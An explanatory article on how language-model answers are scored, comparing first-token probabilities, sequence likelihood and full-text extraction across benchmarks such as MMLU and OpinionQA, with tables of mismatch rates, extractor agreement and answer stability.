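# When a language model's first answer and its finished answer disagree

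## What is being compared and how each reading is taken

A large language model writes its response one small piece at a time, and before each piece it computes a probability for everything it could write next. Researchers can therefore read a model's answer to a question either from the probabilities it computes before writing the first piece or from the complete text. They use both readings in knowledge exams, opinion surveys and safety tests, sometimes under the same benchmark name, and the two do not always agree.

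MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, includes a question about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The options are (A) through transporter proteins called GLUT4, (B) only in the presence of insulin, (C) through the enzyme hexokinase, and (D) through monocarboxylic acid transporters. The right answer is A. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, uses this question as an example in its 2023 article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Suppose a chat model gives C the highest probability of the four letters at the start of its response, then writes "Sure! The answer is A". A grader who compares those starting probabilities would mark the model wrong, while one who reads the text would mark it right. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies such conflicts and illustrates them with a similar case, with C at the first position and A in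 the text.

### Tokens, probabilities and kinds of model

A language model writes in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and are together called the next-token distribution. To produce a response, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens.

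Evaluators usually work with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of token probabilities. A token with probability 1 has log-probability 0, and the value becomes more negative as the token becomes less probable. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but a computer can round the product of many small numbers to zero. Adding the logarithms avoids this.

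A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model respond to requests, as a chat assistant does. It also changes how responses begin, so the model may open with a pleasantry, a refusal, or a chain of thought (reasoning text that precedes the final answer).

### Three ways to score an answer

First-token scoring needs one run of the model. The evaluator supplies a prompt x that contains the question and the lettered options, and compares the probabilities of the letters at the first position of the response:

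first-token answer = the letter o in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(o | x)

Tokens other than the letters play no part. Here is an invented distribution for the glucose question:

| Token | Sure | The | C | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .55 | .30 | .06 | .04 | .03 | .02 |

Under greedy decoding, the model's first token is "Sure" and its full answer is "Sure! The answer is A". First-token scoring picks C because it is the most probable option letter for the first token, at 6%, while 85% of the probability is on words that are not options. Many evaluators then rescale the four letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. The letters total 15% before rescaling, so C rises from 6% to 40% and looks like a moderately confident choice.

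Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) point out in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that researchers commonly use the same name for confidence taken from the raw figure and confidence taken from the rescaled one. In their tests of five small models, switching between the two changed a standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how they defined the model's prediction. Neither figure measures the probability of the answer a model writes after reasoning.

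The two readings in the invented example don't contradict each other, because they condition on different text. The 4% for A is P(A | x). When the model later writes A, the relevant probability is P(A | x, "Sure! The answer is"), which may be close to 100%.

"A", "a" and "A" with a space before it can be three separate tokens, so *Counting on Thinking* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all accepted spellings. Commercial services often return only the 20 most probable tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which applies first-token scoring to survey questions, keeps the option letters that appear among those 20 and rescales their probabilities. Each missing option gets an equal share of the leftover probability, but never more than the least probable option that appears. Other services return no probabilities, so *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral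 reasoning with fables, could not take a first-token reading from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models in its sample.

Sequence-likelihood scoring uses the full text of each candidate answer. The evaluator appends a candidate a, made of tokens a₁ to aₘ, to the prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

S(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁ … aₘ₋₁)

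The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer. The evaluator supplies every token and records only the probability the model assigns to it, so the model generates no text. If each candidate is a single letter, m is 1 and the procedure reduces to first-token scoring.

Each additional token adds a negative number, so the plain sum favours short answers. A common remedy is to average over tokens, S(a)/m, which can reverse a ranking even though the model's probabilities are unchanged. In another invented example, one candidate has two tokens at -1.0 each and its rival has four at -0.7 each. The shorter answer has the higher sum (-2.0 against -2.8), but the longer one has the higher average (-0.7 against -1.0).

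Evaluators have no agreed rule for combining token log-probabilities into a score for an answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, lists four options: the plain sum, the sum divided by the number of tokens, the sum divided by the number of characters, and a correction that subtracts the log-probability of the same answer after the bare word "Answer:". The correction helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "Whirlpool bath" where "Bathtub" is the more usual word. *JET* (Ding, 2026), a recent system for choosing among fixed answers, uses the plain sum, and Ding acknowledges that wording, token length and the set of candidates all affect the outcome. How text is split into tokens also affects the score. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites a finding that a string can become up to 17 times more probable when the vocabulary holds it as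 one token instead of two.

A candidate can have a high score even if the model would not write it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate check for whether the model would, which requires each token of the candidate to be the most probable token in the entire vocabulary at its position. In the glucose example, "C" fails this check because "Sure" is far more probable as the first token.

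In full-text scoring the model writes its response y, and an answer extractor E decides which option, if any, the response gives:

finished answer = E(y)

E has no standard form. It can be a rule that searches for phrases such as "the answer is", a trained classifier, or another language model acting as judge. Its error rate can be high. On responses to opinion questions, Wang and colleagues found that string matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time, while a classifier they trained on about a thousand labelled responses did so 99% of the time.

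Karmakar and Chatterjee found a worse case in their own software. They asked five models to reason step by step through ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options. Their extractor gave credit only if the response, or its last line, began with the correct letter. Average accuracy was 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Searching the same responses for answer phrases gave an accuracy of about 76%. Full-text scoring is closer to what a user sees, but a low score can still come from the extractor rather than the model.

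### First-token answer, opening verdict and finished answer

The *first-token answer* is the option with the highest probability at the first position of the response, whether or not the model would write it there. In the glucose example it is C, which never appears in the response. The *opening verdict* is the first answer the response states, such as "Yes", "B" or "I can't help with that". In the example it is A, five words in. The *finished answer* is what the response as a whole asserts or delivers, which in the example is also A.

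The opening verdict and the finished answer can differ as well. A model might begin with "B", explain that insulin works by bringing GLUT4 transporters to the cell surface, and conclude that the correct option is A. An extractor that stops at the first letter will record B as the finished answer.

The first-token answer and the opening verdict are the same if decoding is greedy and the most probable first token in the whole vocabulary is an option letter, because the model then writes that letter first. *MORABLES* compares the two ways of taking the letter and notes that they can diverge only at temperatures above zero. That holds only for responses that open with a letter, not for those that open with "Sure".

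The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which the first-token answer differs from the finished answer:

mismatch rate = (questions where the two differ) / (all questions)

A refusal in the text counts as a mismatch if the first-token answer is a substantive option. Wang and colleagues measured mismatch rates above 60% for one small chat model. Comparing the accuracy of the two readings can hide most of their disagreement. If they conflict on 20 out of 100 questions and each is right on 10 of those, their accuracy is the same. Accuracy is also meaningless for opinion questions, where no option is correct.

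### What "first token" means for a reasoning model

Reasoning models write a long thinking block before the answer the user sees, and special control tokens mark where the block begins and ends. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) divides this output into a think phase and an answer phase. The first token such a model generates belongs to the thinking and usually starts a stock phrase.

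That token may carry little information about the answer, even when the model is almost certain to produce it. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, put nearly all the probability on a single opening token. Forcing the model to begin with one of the other top-20 tokens hardly changed the share of correct results.

Researchers have therefore moved the reading to other positions:

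- After the completed thinking block. *Counting on Thinking* reads its answer scores at this boundary, and *LUMOS* (2026) computes the probability of an answer given both the question and the generated reasoning.
- After an empty thinking block that the evaluator inserts. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, do this to predict from one token whether a response will be a refusal, a greeting or a substantive reply.
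- At the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses this position in text that the model has already generated, which makes it closer to an opening verdict.

These readings can give different letters for the same question. The probabilities after a full thinking block reflect the reasoning's conclusion, while those after an empty one reflect how the model would answer without reasoning, which is not how people normally use it. A reasoning model's visible response begins after its thinking block, so its first-token answer should be read there, with the reasoning in place. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) divides full text the same way, labeling only the final response, not the thinking, as refusal or compliance.

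### Why benchmarks began with probabilities

Early tests used base models, which had no information about the expected form of the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes this problem in a task where the model must supply the last word of a passage. A base model spreads its probability over every reasonable continuation, including ones that extend the sentence beyond one word, because nothing in the prompt indicates that one word is enough. Adding several solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on the task from 76% to 86%.

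For multiple-choice questions, the GPT-3 researchers scored the text of each answer by its likelihood after the word "Answer:". MMLU, also from 2020, labeled the options with letters and scored the letters. Reading probabilities at a fixed position meant that the model did not have to follow instructions or keep to an output format.

Scoring by letter did not remove the problem of format altogether, because a model must first learn how to use a lettered list. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model, scored 72% on easy science questions when Biderman and colleagues compared the likelihoods of the answer texts, but 27%, close to chance, when they compared letters. Gu and colleagues found that another model's letter scores stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens of training, while its answer-text scores were already informative. Strong models score higher with letters. Llama 3 70B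 got 94% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69% with answer texts.

Saving computation was another reason. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) note that likelihood scoring takes one run of the model per candidate answer, while a written response takes one run per token. They cut evaluation time by a factor of 35 on average by converting written tasks to likelihood tasks. First-token scoring takes even less computation, since a single run gives the probabilities of all the answer letters.

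Reading probabilities over a fixed set of letters also removes the need for an answer extractor. Two sentences can express the same answer in different words, and Biderman and colleagues observe that the best automatic tools for recognising this are language models, the kind of system being tested.

The shared name "MMLU" soon covered several procedures. In 2023 users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that the LLaMA models scored far lower there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face ran three implementations of the test on the same models. The original code picked the most probable of the four letters. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and gave credit only if it was the correct letter. The Evaluation Harness, a software library that Biderman and colleagues develop, at that time compared the likelihoods of full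 answers, letter and text together. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Most probable letter (original) | Letter the model writes (HELM) | Likelihood of full answer (Harness, January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by more than six points in the first two columns and trails it in the third. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap. The Harness maintainers later changed their version to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a similar discrepancy for Google's Gemini, which scored 71.8% in Google's report and 65.2% in an outside measurement.

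The first two columns are close because these were base models prompted with five solved examples, which make a letter the natural next token. In an example from Hugging Face, the most probable token is instead a stray word, "Zygote". The original code can still award the point if the correct letter is the most probable of the answer letters, while HELM awards nothing. This was rare with base models, but instruction tuning made it common because tuned models often begin with a word such as "Sure".

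Researchers draw different conclusions from the conflict. Some treat the written response as the model's answer, because users receive and act on it. Others hold that the probabilities contain information that a single written response doesn't show, and that many mismatches come from reading the probabilities at the wrong position. Still others hold that the model's answer is often settled before it explains anything, so the explanation justifies an answer it did not produce.

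## The case for judging the written answer

People who use a chat assistant act on its text but never see the probabilities behind its first token. Researchers who favour full-text scoring conclude that the text is the model's behaviour, and that a test should score what a user would get. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) defend full-text scoring in *Beyond Probabilities* because it matches "how people typically use LLMs". In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues argue that first-token scoring is a poor guide to how a model behaves with users, and they measure how far it falls short.

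The argument applies to chat models in particular. In *Look at the Text*, a follow-up from largely the same team, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) accept that probabilities suited base models and older classifiers such as BERT, which could only choose among the given options. A tuned model can state its choice in words, so that reason for avoiding the text no longer holds.

Lyu and colleagues go further and question the multiple-choice test itself. Users seldom supply a list of options, and they ask for things that no list can cover, such as a story or holiday suggestions. A multiple-choice exam therefore only approximates real use, even with full-text scoring. They compared MMLU scores by subject with votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. The scores tracked the votes more closely in subjects such as politics and business than in college physics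 or formal logic. This is weak evidence because they compared only five models.

### How often the two readings conflict

Wang and colleagues tested six chat models from 2023. Three were Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other three were two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, all from the French company Mistral. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions by the Pew Research Center. The researchers kept 414 OpinionQA questions that ask for views on public issues and dropped those about personal circumstances. They asked each model every question ten times, with the options in different orders, and averaged the mismatch rate over the ten runs.

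They also varied the instruction:

- **Low constraint:** select one of the listed options.
- **Medium constraint:** select one and give only a single letter.
- **High constraint:** select one and start the answer with a single letter.
- **Example template:** select one, with a dummy question as a model. Its options read "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", and it ends with "Answer: C".

The answer extractor, which was 99% accurate, was a version of Mistral 7B trained on labelled responses. Without that training, the same model was only 35% accurate, or 72% with four examples in its prompt. The researchers included "Refused" among the options for the first-token reading, so that method could register refusals too.

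On the opinion questions, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% in the 7B model to 13.3% in the 70B model. Moving from the low to the high constraint reduced mismatch in every model except the second version of Mistral 7B, but did not eliminate it. On MMLU, with the medium constraint, the results in per cent were:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
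| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Every model scored higher when judged by its written answer than by its first token, and the gap was widest for the models whose two answers disagreed most often. First-token scoring therefore understated what the smaller Llama models could do for a user.

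In Mistral 7B v0.2, similar accuracy hides disagreement. Out of every 1,000 questions, the model's first and finished answers differ on 102, yet the number of correct answers differs by only four. An evaluator can ignore this disagreement if they want one overall score, but not if they want to know how the model answers a particular question.

These mismatch rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. Lyu and colleagues also compared first-token and written answers, on ten models, but ended the first-token prompt with "The correct answer is" so that a letter was the natural next token. For Llama 2 7B, the two answers agreed on 81.4% of MMLU questions, compared with 48.6% in the study by Wang and colleagues. For Mistral 7B, Lyu and colleagues found lower agreement, 39.2%, compared with the 85% to 90% that Wang and colleagues found for its two versions. A mismatch rate therefore means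 little unless the prompt and the extraction method are reported with it.

### Where the conflicts come from

Many responses open with a preamble. One model was asked to compare American universities with those of other developed nations and to give only a letter. It began with "Sure!", referred to the information in the question, and then chose "C. Above average". Gemma 7B, a Google model that Wang and colleagues tested in *Look at the Text*, usually repeated the word "Answer:" before its letter. Conflicts like these may come from formatting rather than a changed answer.

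Refusals are a second cause, and they matter more to a user. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, while the 70B model refused fewer than 10%. Wang and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it chose the "Refused" option or declined in its own words. OpinionQA's creators had reported that models rarely refused, but they relied on probabilities and left "Refused" out of the possible answers.

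Refusals also turned up in the knowledge test, MMLU. In its "moral scenarios" subject, the model reads two short stories and decides whether each narrator did something clearly wrong. In one question, one narrator brakes hard to avoid a ball in the road and the other teaches children the xylophone. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in the subject. Full-text scoring gives it zero, which reflects the fact that a user would have received no answers. First-token scoring still picks a letter for each question and gives credit when it is correct.

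The third cause was the example template, which was meant to show the required format. It produced more mismatch than the high-constraint instruction in five of the six models. In Llama 2 70B, the first-token probabilities followed the "Answer: C" in the template's dummy question. The first-token answer was C about 85% of the time with this template, compared with 32.1% with the high-constraint instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

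When the researchers changed that line to "Answer: A/B/C", the choices shifted towards A and B in both readings, though the written answers were less sensitive to the template. Wang and colleagues advise against including example answers in opinion surveys, since opinion questions have no correct answer.

### Whether written answers are steadier

If a model's answer changes when someone reorders the options, it is poor evidence of knowledge or of a stable opinion. Both papers by Wang and colleagues measure this with entropy:

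H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. If four runs all give the same answer, H is 0. If three agree and one differs, it is 0.81, and if they split evenly between two answers, it is 1.

In *My Answer is C*, reordering the options under the low constraint gave Llama 2 7B an entropy of 1.19 by first token and 0.41 by text. For Mixtral the text was the less steady of the two, at 0.68 against 0.52. *Look at the Text* examines the question more closely with four models and five kinds of change to MMLU questions. For misspellings and swapped words, the researchers made four altered versions of each question. They ran each version with five option orders and kept the majority answer, so that the effect of order would not distort the result. They tested reordering separately. Some of the results:

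| Model | Mismatch rate | Entropy with typos (first token / text) | Entropy with reordered options (first token / text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

The text answer was clearly steadier than the first token in the three models with high mismatch, but not in Mistral. Accuracy followed the same pattern, most clearly for Gemma, which scored 50.8% by text and 30.2% by first token. Mistral usually begins with the option letter, so its two readings measure nearly the same thing. Its text answers were slightly less steady under typos because the model sometimes wrote that no option was correct, which the first-token reading could not record.

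Adding three options to each question ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") had a larger effect. It changed the first-token answer on up to about 70% of questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, but changed the written answer on far fewer. For Mistral, both answers changed on about a quarter of questions.

Correcting the first-token reading might be enough to make it usable, and *Look at the Text* tests two ways to do this. The first is to read a later token, which is the second for Llama 2 (which always starts with a space) and the third for Gemma (after "Answer:"). This made the readings slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers. The second, PriDe, estimates a model's preference for particular letters and removes it from the probabilities. The written answers of Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B still showed less letter bias than the corrected probabilities.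 For Mistral, PriDe improved on the plain first-token reading in both bias and accuracy. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at the text whenever the mismatch rate is unknown. The evidence supports that advice, although the link they draw between mismatch and steadiness is based on four models.

Consistency can also make the written answers look better than they are. The researchers measure letter bias by how much a model's success rate varies with the position of the correct answer. In "moral scenarios", Llama 2 7B answers none of the questions correctly, wherever the correct answer is placed, so its written answers show no letter bias by this measure. A model that refuses the same question in every version likewise has an entropy of zero, so some of the consistency of Llama 2's text comes from its refusals.

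More recent models give similar results on steadiness. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models to predict how particular people had answered political surveys in the United States and Germany. They presented the options as letters or as full text, in the original or the reverse order, and measured how far each method's answers agreed across the four formats. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 by first token and 0.76 when they wrote freely and then classified their own text. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters were steadier by first token, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.20 for the text.

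Ahnert and colleagues also tested an intermediate method, in which software restricts the model to writing a valid option inside a fixed template. It was almost as steady as free writing in the large models, at 0.74, and restricted methods like this predicted the human answers best overall. Much of the gain over first-token scoring therefore seems to come from having the model write a complete answer, and long free text may not be necessary.

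### What is known about newer models

Both papers by Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates are now out of date. No one seems to have published comparable rates for the chat models of 2025 and 2026. Such rates are also harder to measure now, because several commercial services do not return token probabilities and researchers must read a reasoning model's first-token answer after its thinking.

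In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the most probable first token was an option letter when chat models from 2024 answered MMLU questions. The share was 85.9% for Qwen 2 7B, 27.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Mismatches could therefore still occur in models newer than Llama 2, though a model that opens with other words may still finish with the option its first-token probabilities favoured. The paper's remedy, prefilling, is part of the case for reading probabilities.

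In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. The scorer compared the probabilities of those five numbers at the first position. On 118 of 120 prompts tested with the 4B model, the most probable token there was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, but the scorer rescaled them and still produced a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at distinguishing readers who were right from readers who were wrong.

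The written forecasts were not a good substitute for the probabilities. The 14B model wrote "70" on 232 of 240 passages, so its answers gave almost no information about any one reader. Guo and colleagues got better forecasts by starting the model's sentence for it and then using the probabilities. The text showed more accurately what the model would write, but it contained less information about the quantity they wanted to predict.

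### The text also needs interpreting

The main objection to full-text scoring is that someone has to identify the answer in each response, and an automatic extractor can get it wrong. When one model in the study by Wang and colleagues was asked how other countries saw the United States under President Biden, it gave two answers, "a little more positively" and "a lot more positively", and explained why it could not settle on one. The human annotator recorded both answers, and the researchers counted their extractor as right if it returned either.

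Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, tested how well several methods of identifying a model's answer match human readers. They collected responses to MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four people read a sample of 1,000 responses and marked each with a letter or as having no valid answer, for example because the model refused, contradicted itself or was cut off at the length limit. The table shows agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Search rules look for set phrases, and xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers. The last row shows how well the readers agreed with one another.

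| Method | No format instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed answer format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Search rules | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8B version) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

First-token scoring had the lowest agreement under every prompt where it could be used, which supports judging the written answer. But the extractors were least reliable on step-by-step reasoning, which models now use for most difficult questions. The search rules found no answer in 8.2% of step-by-step responses, compared with 0.6% when the prompt required a fixed format.

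Requiring a fixed format makes answers easier to extract but can make them worse. On science, technology and mathematics questions, the eight models averaged 47.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 43.6% with a fixed format, with xFinder extracting the answers in both cases. An evaluator who requires a fixed format to simplify scoring may therefore underestimate how well a model performs in ordinary use.

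Some responses argue for one option and then state another. In an example from Molfese and colleagues, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers marked such responses as having no valid answer, while xFinder usually returned the last letter. To test this weakness, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash replace the final answers in real responses with ones that contradicted the reasoning. They checked the results by hand and kept 1,000. The two versions of xFinder flagged only 1.9% and 0.6% of these as invalid. On another 1,000 responses, which argued for several answers at once, the two versions flagged 10.9% and 0.9%.

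The researchers built these cases on purpose, so the figures do not show how often models contradict themselves. It is also debatable whether returning "B" for the Venus response is an error. A user who looks only at the last line will think the answer is "Africa", while one who reads the explanation may think it is "Europe". The principle that the text is the behaviour does not determine which reading is correct.

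Extractors can also supply an answer that the response lacks. Molfese and colleagues gave the extractor xFinder responses that did not commit to any option. When responses to ARC-Challenge science questions used one such wording, the 8B version of xFinder assigned a letter to 67.6% of them, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. It was apparently answering the questions itself. A benchmark that uses such an extractor may credit the tested model with the extractor's knowledge.

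Smaller differences in procedure also affect measured accuracy. *My Answer is C* and *Look at the Text* both report a first-token accuracy of 34.9% for Llama 2 7B on MMLU, but their text accuracies are 41.0% and 43.1%, respectively. Either the written responses or the way answers were extracted from them must have differed.

Supporters of full-text scoring can reply that most of this is an engineering problem. The human readers agreed closely even on step-by-step responses, so nearly all of those responses had an answer that people could identify. Newer judges are also far stronger than the xFinder models. Guo and colleagues asked Grok 4.6 whether pieces of model text carried out a given instruction, and it matched the human verdict on all 99 pieces on which three people were unanimous. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra agreed with Grok on about 98% of a larger set. That task did not involve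 spotting a contradiction between an argument and its last line, so these results don't show whether newer judges can handle the hardest cases.

### When a program acts on the output

The argument from users depends on a more general principle, that which part of the output counts as behaviour depends on who or what acts on it. A person in a conversation normally acts on the finished answer. Some programs act on a much smaller part of the output, and for them the same principle supports judging that part instead.

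*System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that a model might make without deliberating, treats open models as classifiers. One question is which of four dates falls 80 days after 18 March 1968. The prompt tells the model to reply with only a label, and the software reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D where the answer would start. For GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, it reads them after the reasoning. If a company sorted customer messages this way, the model would write no answer, and the label probabilities would determine what happened to each message.

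Evaluation software already contains such programs. Guo and colleagues examined AlpacaEval, which ranks chat models by having another model judge their responses. Of its 44 judge configurations, 12 use the judge's probabilities over a fixed set of labels. In OpenCompass, another evaluation library, 27 of 131 judge configurations quote a lettered question and take the first A or B in the judge's output, so anything the judge writes afterwards has no effect on the score.

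Programs that parse the text may stop before they reach the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee's rule for choosing the letter for their confidence figures takes the first character of the response if it is an option letter. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "A possible answer could be C". Karmakar and Chatterjee's rule would record A for this response, where a human reader would record C.

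A first-token reading can therefore have practical consequences even when it is a bad measurement. The library lm-polygraph estimates how confident a model is in an answer by asking it whether the answer is true and reading the probability that its first token is "True". Guo and colleagues found this measure enabled in 23 of the library's 30 configurations. On MMLU questions, the Qwen3 models were usually about to write an option letter at that point, and the resulting confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Testing the models only by their written answers would not have revealed the fault, because the program never uses those answers.

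## The case for reading the probabilities

Two models can both write "B" even though one gave B a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Full-text scoring treats these responses as equal. Reading the probabilities shows how close the alternatives were, takes one run of the model and needs no answer extractor. Researchers who favour this method accept that the result depends on where in the text the probabilities are read, and argue for reading them at a point where the model is expected to give its answer.

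### Measuring a probability instead of asking

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue for reading the probabilities directly in tests of grammar and meaning. To test whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject, a researcher can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the phrase in a question that asks which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words as the answer. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. But the question also tests whether the model can report on a sentence quoted to it, an ability that Hu and Levy call metalinguistic judgement.

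Hu and Levy tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), and pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. Measuring the probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking the model, or better. The less a question resembled the plain text, the less the answers agreed with the direct measurement. They conclude that a model that fails when asked may still have learned the rule. They suggest a parallel with the distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does).

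Hu and Levy also used token probabilities to read the answers to their questions, such as "Yes" and "No" or "1" and "2", so this experiment did not compare probabilities with written answers. By their classification, first-token scoring of a multiple-choice exam counts as asking the model, because it has to process a question and a list of labels. Their results directly support comparing the probabilities of the sentences themselves, as sequence-likelihood scoring does, but give much weaker support to first-token scoring.

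Later studies also weaken the claim that direct measurement is more accurate than asking the model. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cites findings that the gap shrinks in larger models, and that asking can be slightly more accurate in the largest. Its own results suggest that asking can be more robust when sentences differ from the model's usual style. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of implied meaning, the two methods often gave different results, but neither was consistently better. The finding that the methods measure different things has therefore held up better than the finding that direct measurement is more accurate.

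Some questions cannot be answered by direct measurement. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) examines whether a model takes an ambiguous "he" to mean John or Bill. The word is "he" in both cases, so its probability cannot show which man the model takes it to mean, and the researchers have to ask the model.

### Rare answers that a few samples miss

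Suppose a model replies to a question with a single word, and gives a harmful reply a probability p of 1%. If an evaluator samples n responses at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the chance that none of them is harmful is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a harmful reply to a question with probability 1%, an evaluator who draws 10 samples has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of missing it, and one who draws 100 still has a 37% chance. Seeing the harmful reply at least once with 95% probability takes 299 samples, or about 3,000 if the reply's probability is 0.1%. Greedy decoding would never produce it. The next-token distribution shows the 1% in a single run. This matters for a widely used model because a million such questions would produce about 10,000 harmful replies.

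The calculation assumes that one token settles the answer. If the model can begin in several ways before it reaches the answer, the probability of a finished answer a is a sum over all those beginnings f:

P(a | x) = Σ P(f | x) × P(a | x, f)

A single next-token distribution gives the full probability of an answer only if the model answers immediately. So in the glucose example, the 4% for A at the first position understates the chance that the model finishes with A.

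### Pooling tokens and averaging over orders

Evaluators can correct several known faults of first-token scoring without generating a full response. One is that an answer's probability may be split between several tokens. Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, describe a system that decides which of three statements about a picture is true. It treats "True", "true", "TRUE" and the versions with a leading space as one answer, S, and adds up their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

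ℓ(S | x) = log Σ P(s | x), summed over every token s in S

Pooling the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same answer can change which answer ranks first. In an invented example, "A" has a probability of 20% and "A" with a leading space has 16%, while "B" has 30% and its spaced version has 2%. The most probable single token is "B", but the pooled totals are 36% for A and 32% for B. The evaluator has to choose carefully which tokens to pool, because a lower-case "a" may be an answer or the start of a phrase such as "a good choice".

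Pasa and colleagues' system also produces information that a written verdict would lose. For each statement, it subtracts the pooled log-probability of "False" from that of "True". For a picture of a dish of rice and meat, this margin was 5.12 for the correct statement, that the food was Middle Eastern, and 4.62 for the false statement that it was Indian. If only the two pooled answers are counted, the probability of "True" was 99.4% for the first statement and 99.0% for the second. A written verdict would probably have been "True" for both, but the margins at least ranked the correct statement higher.

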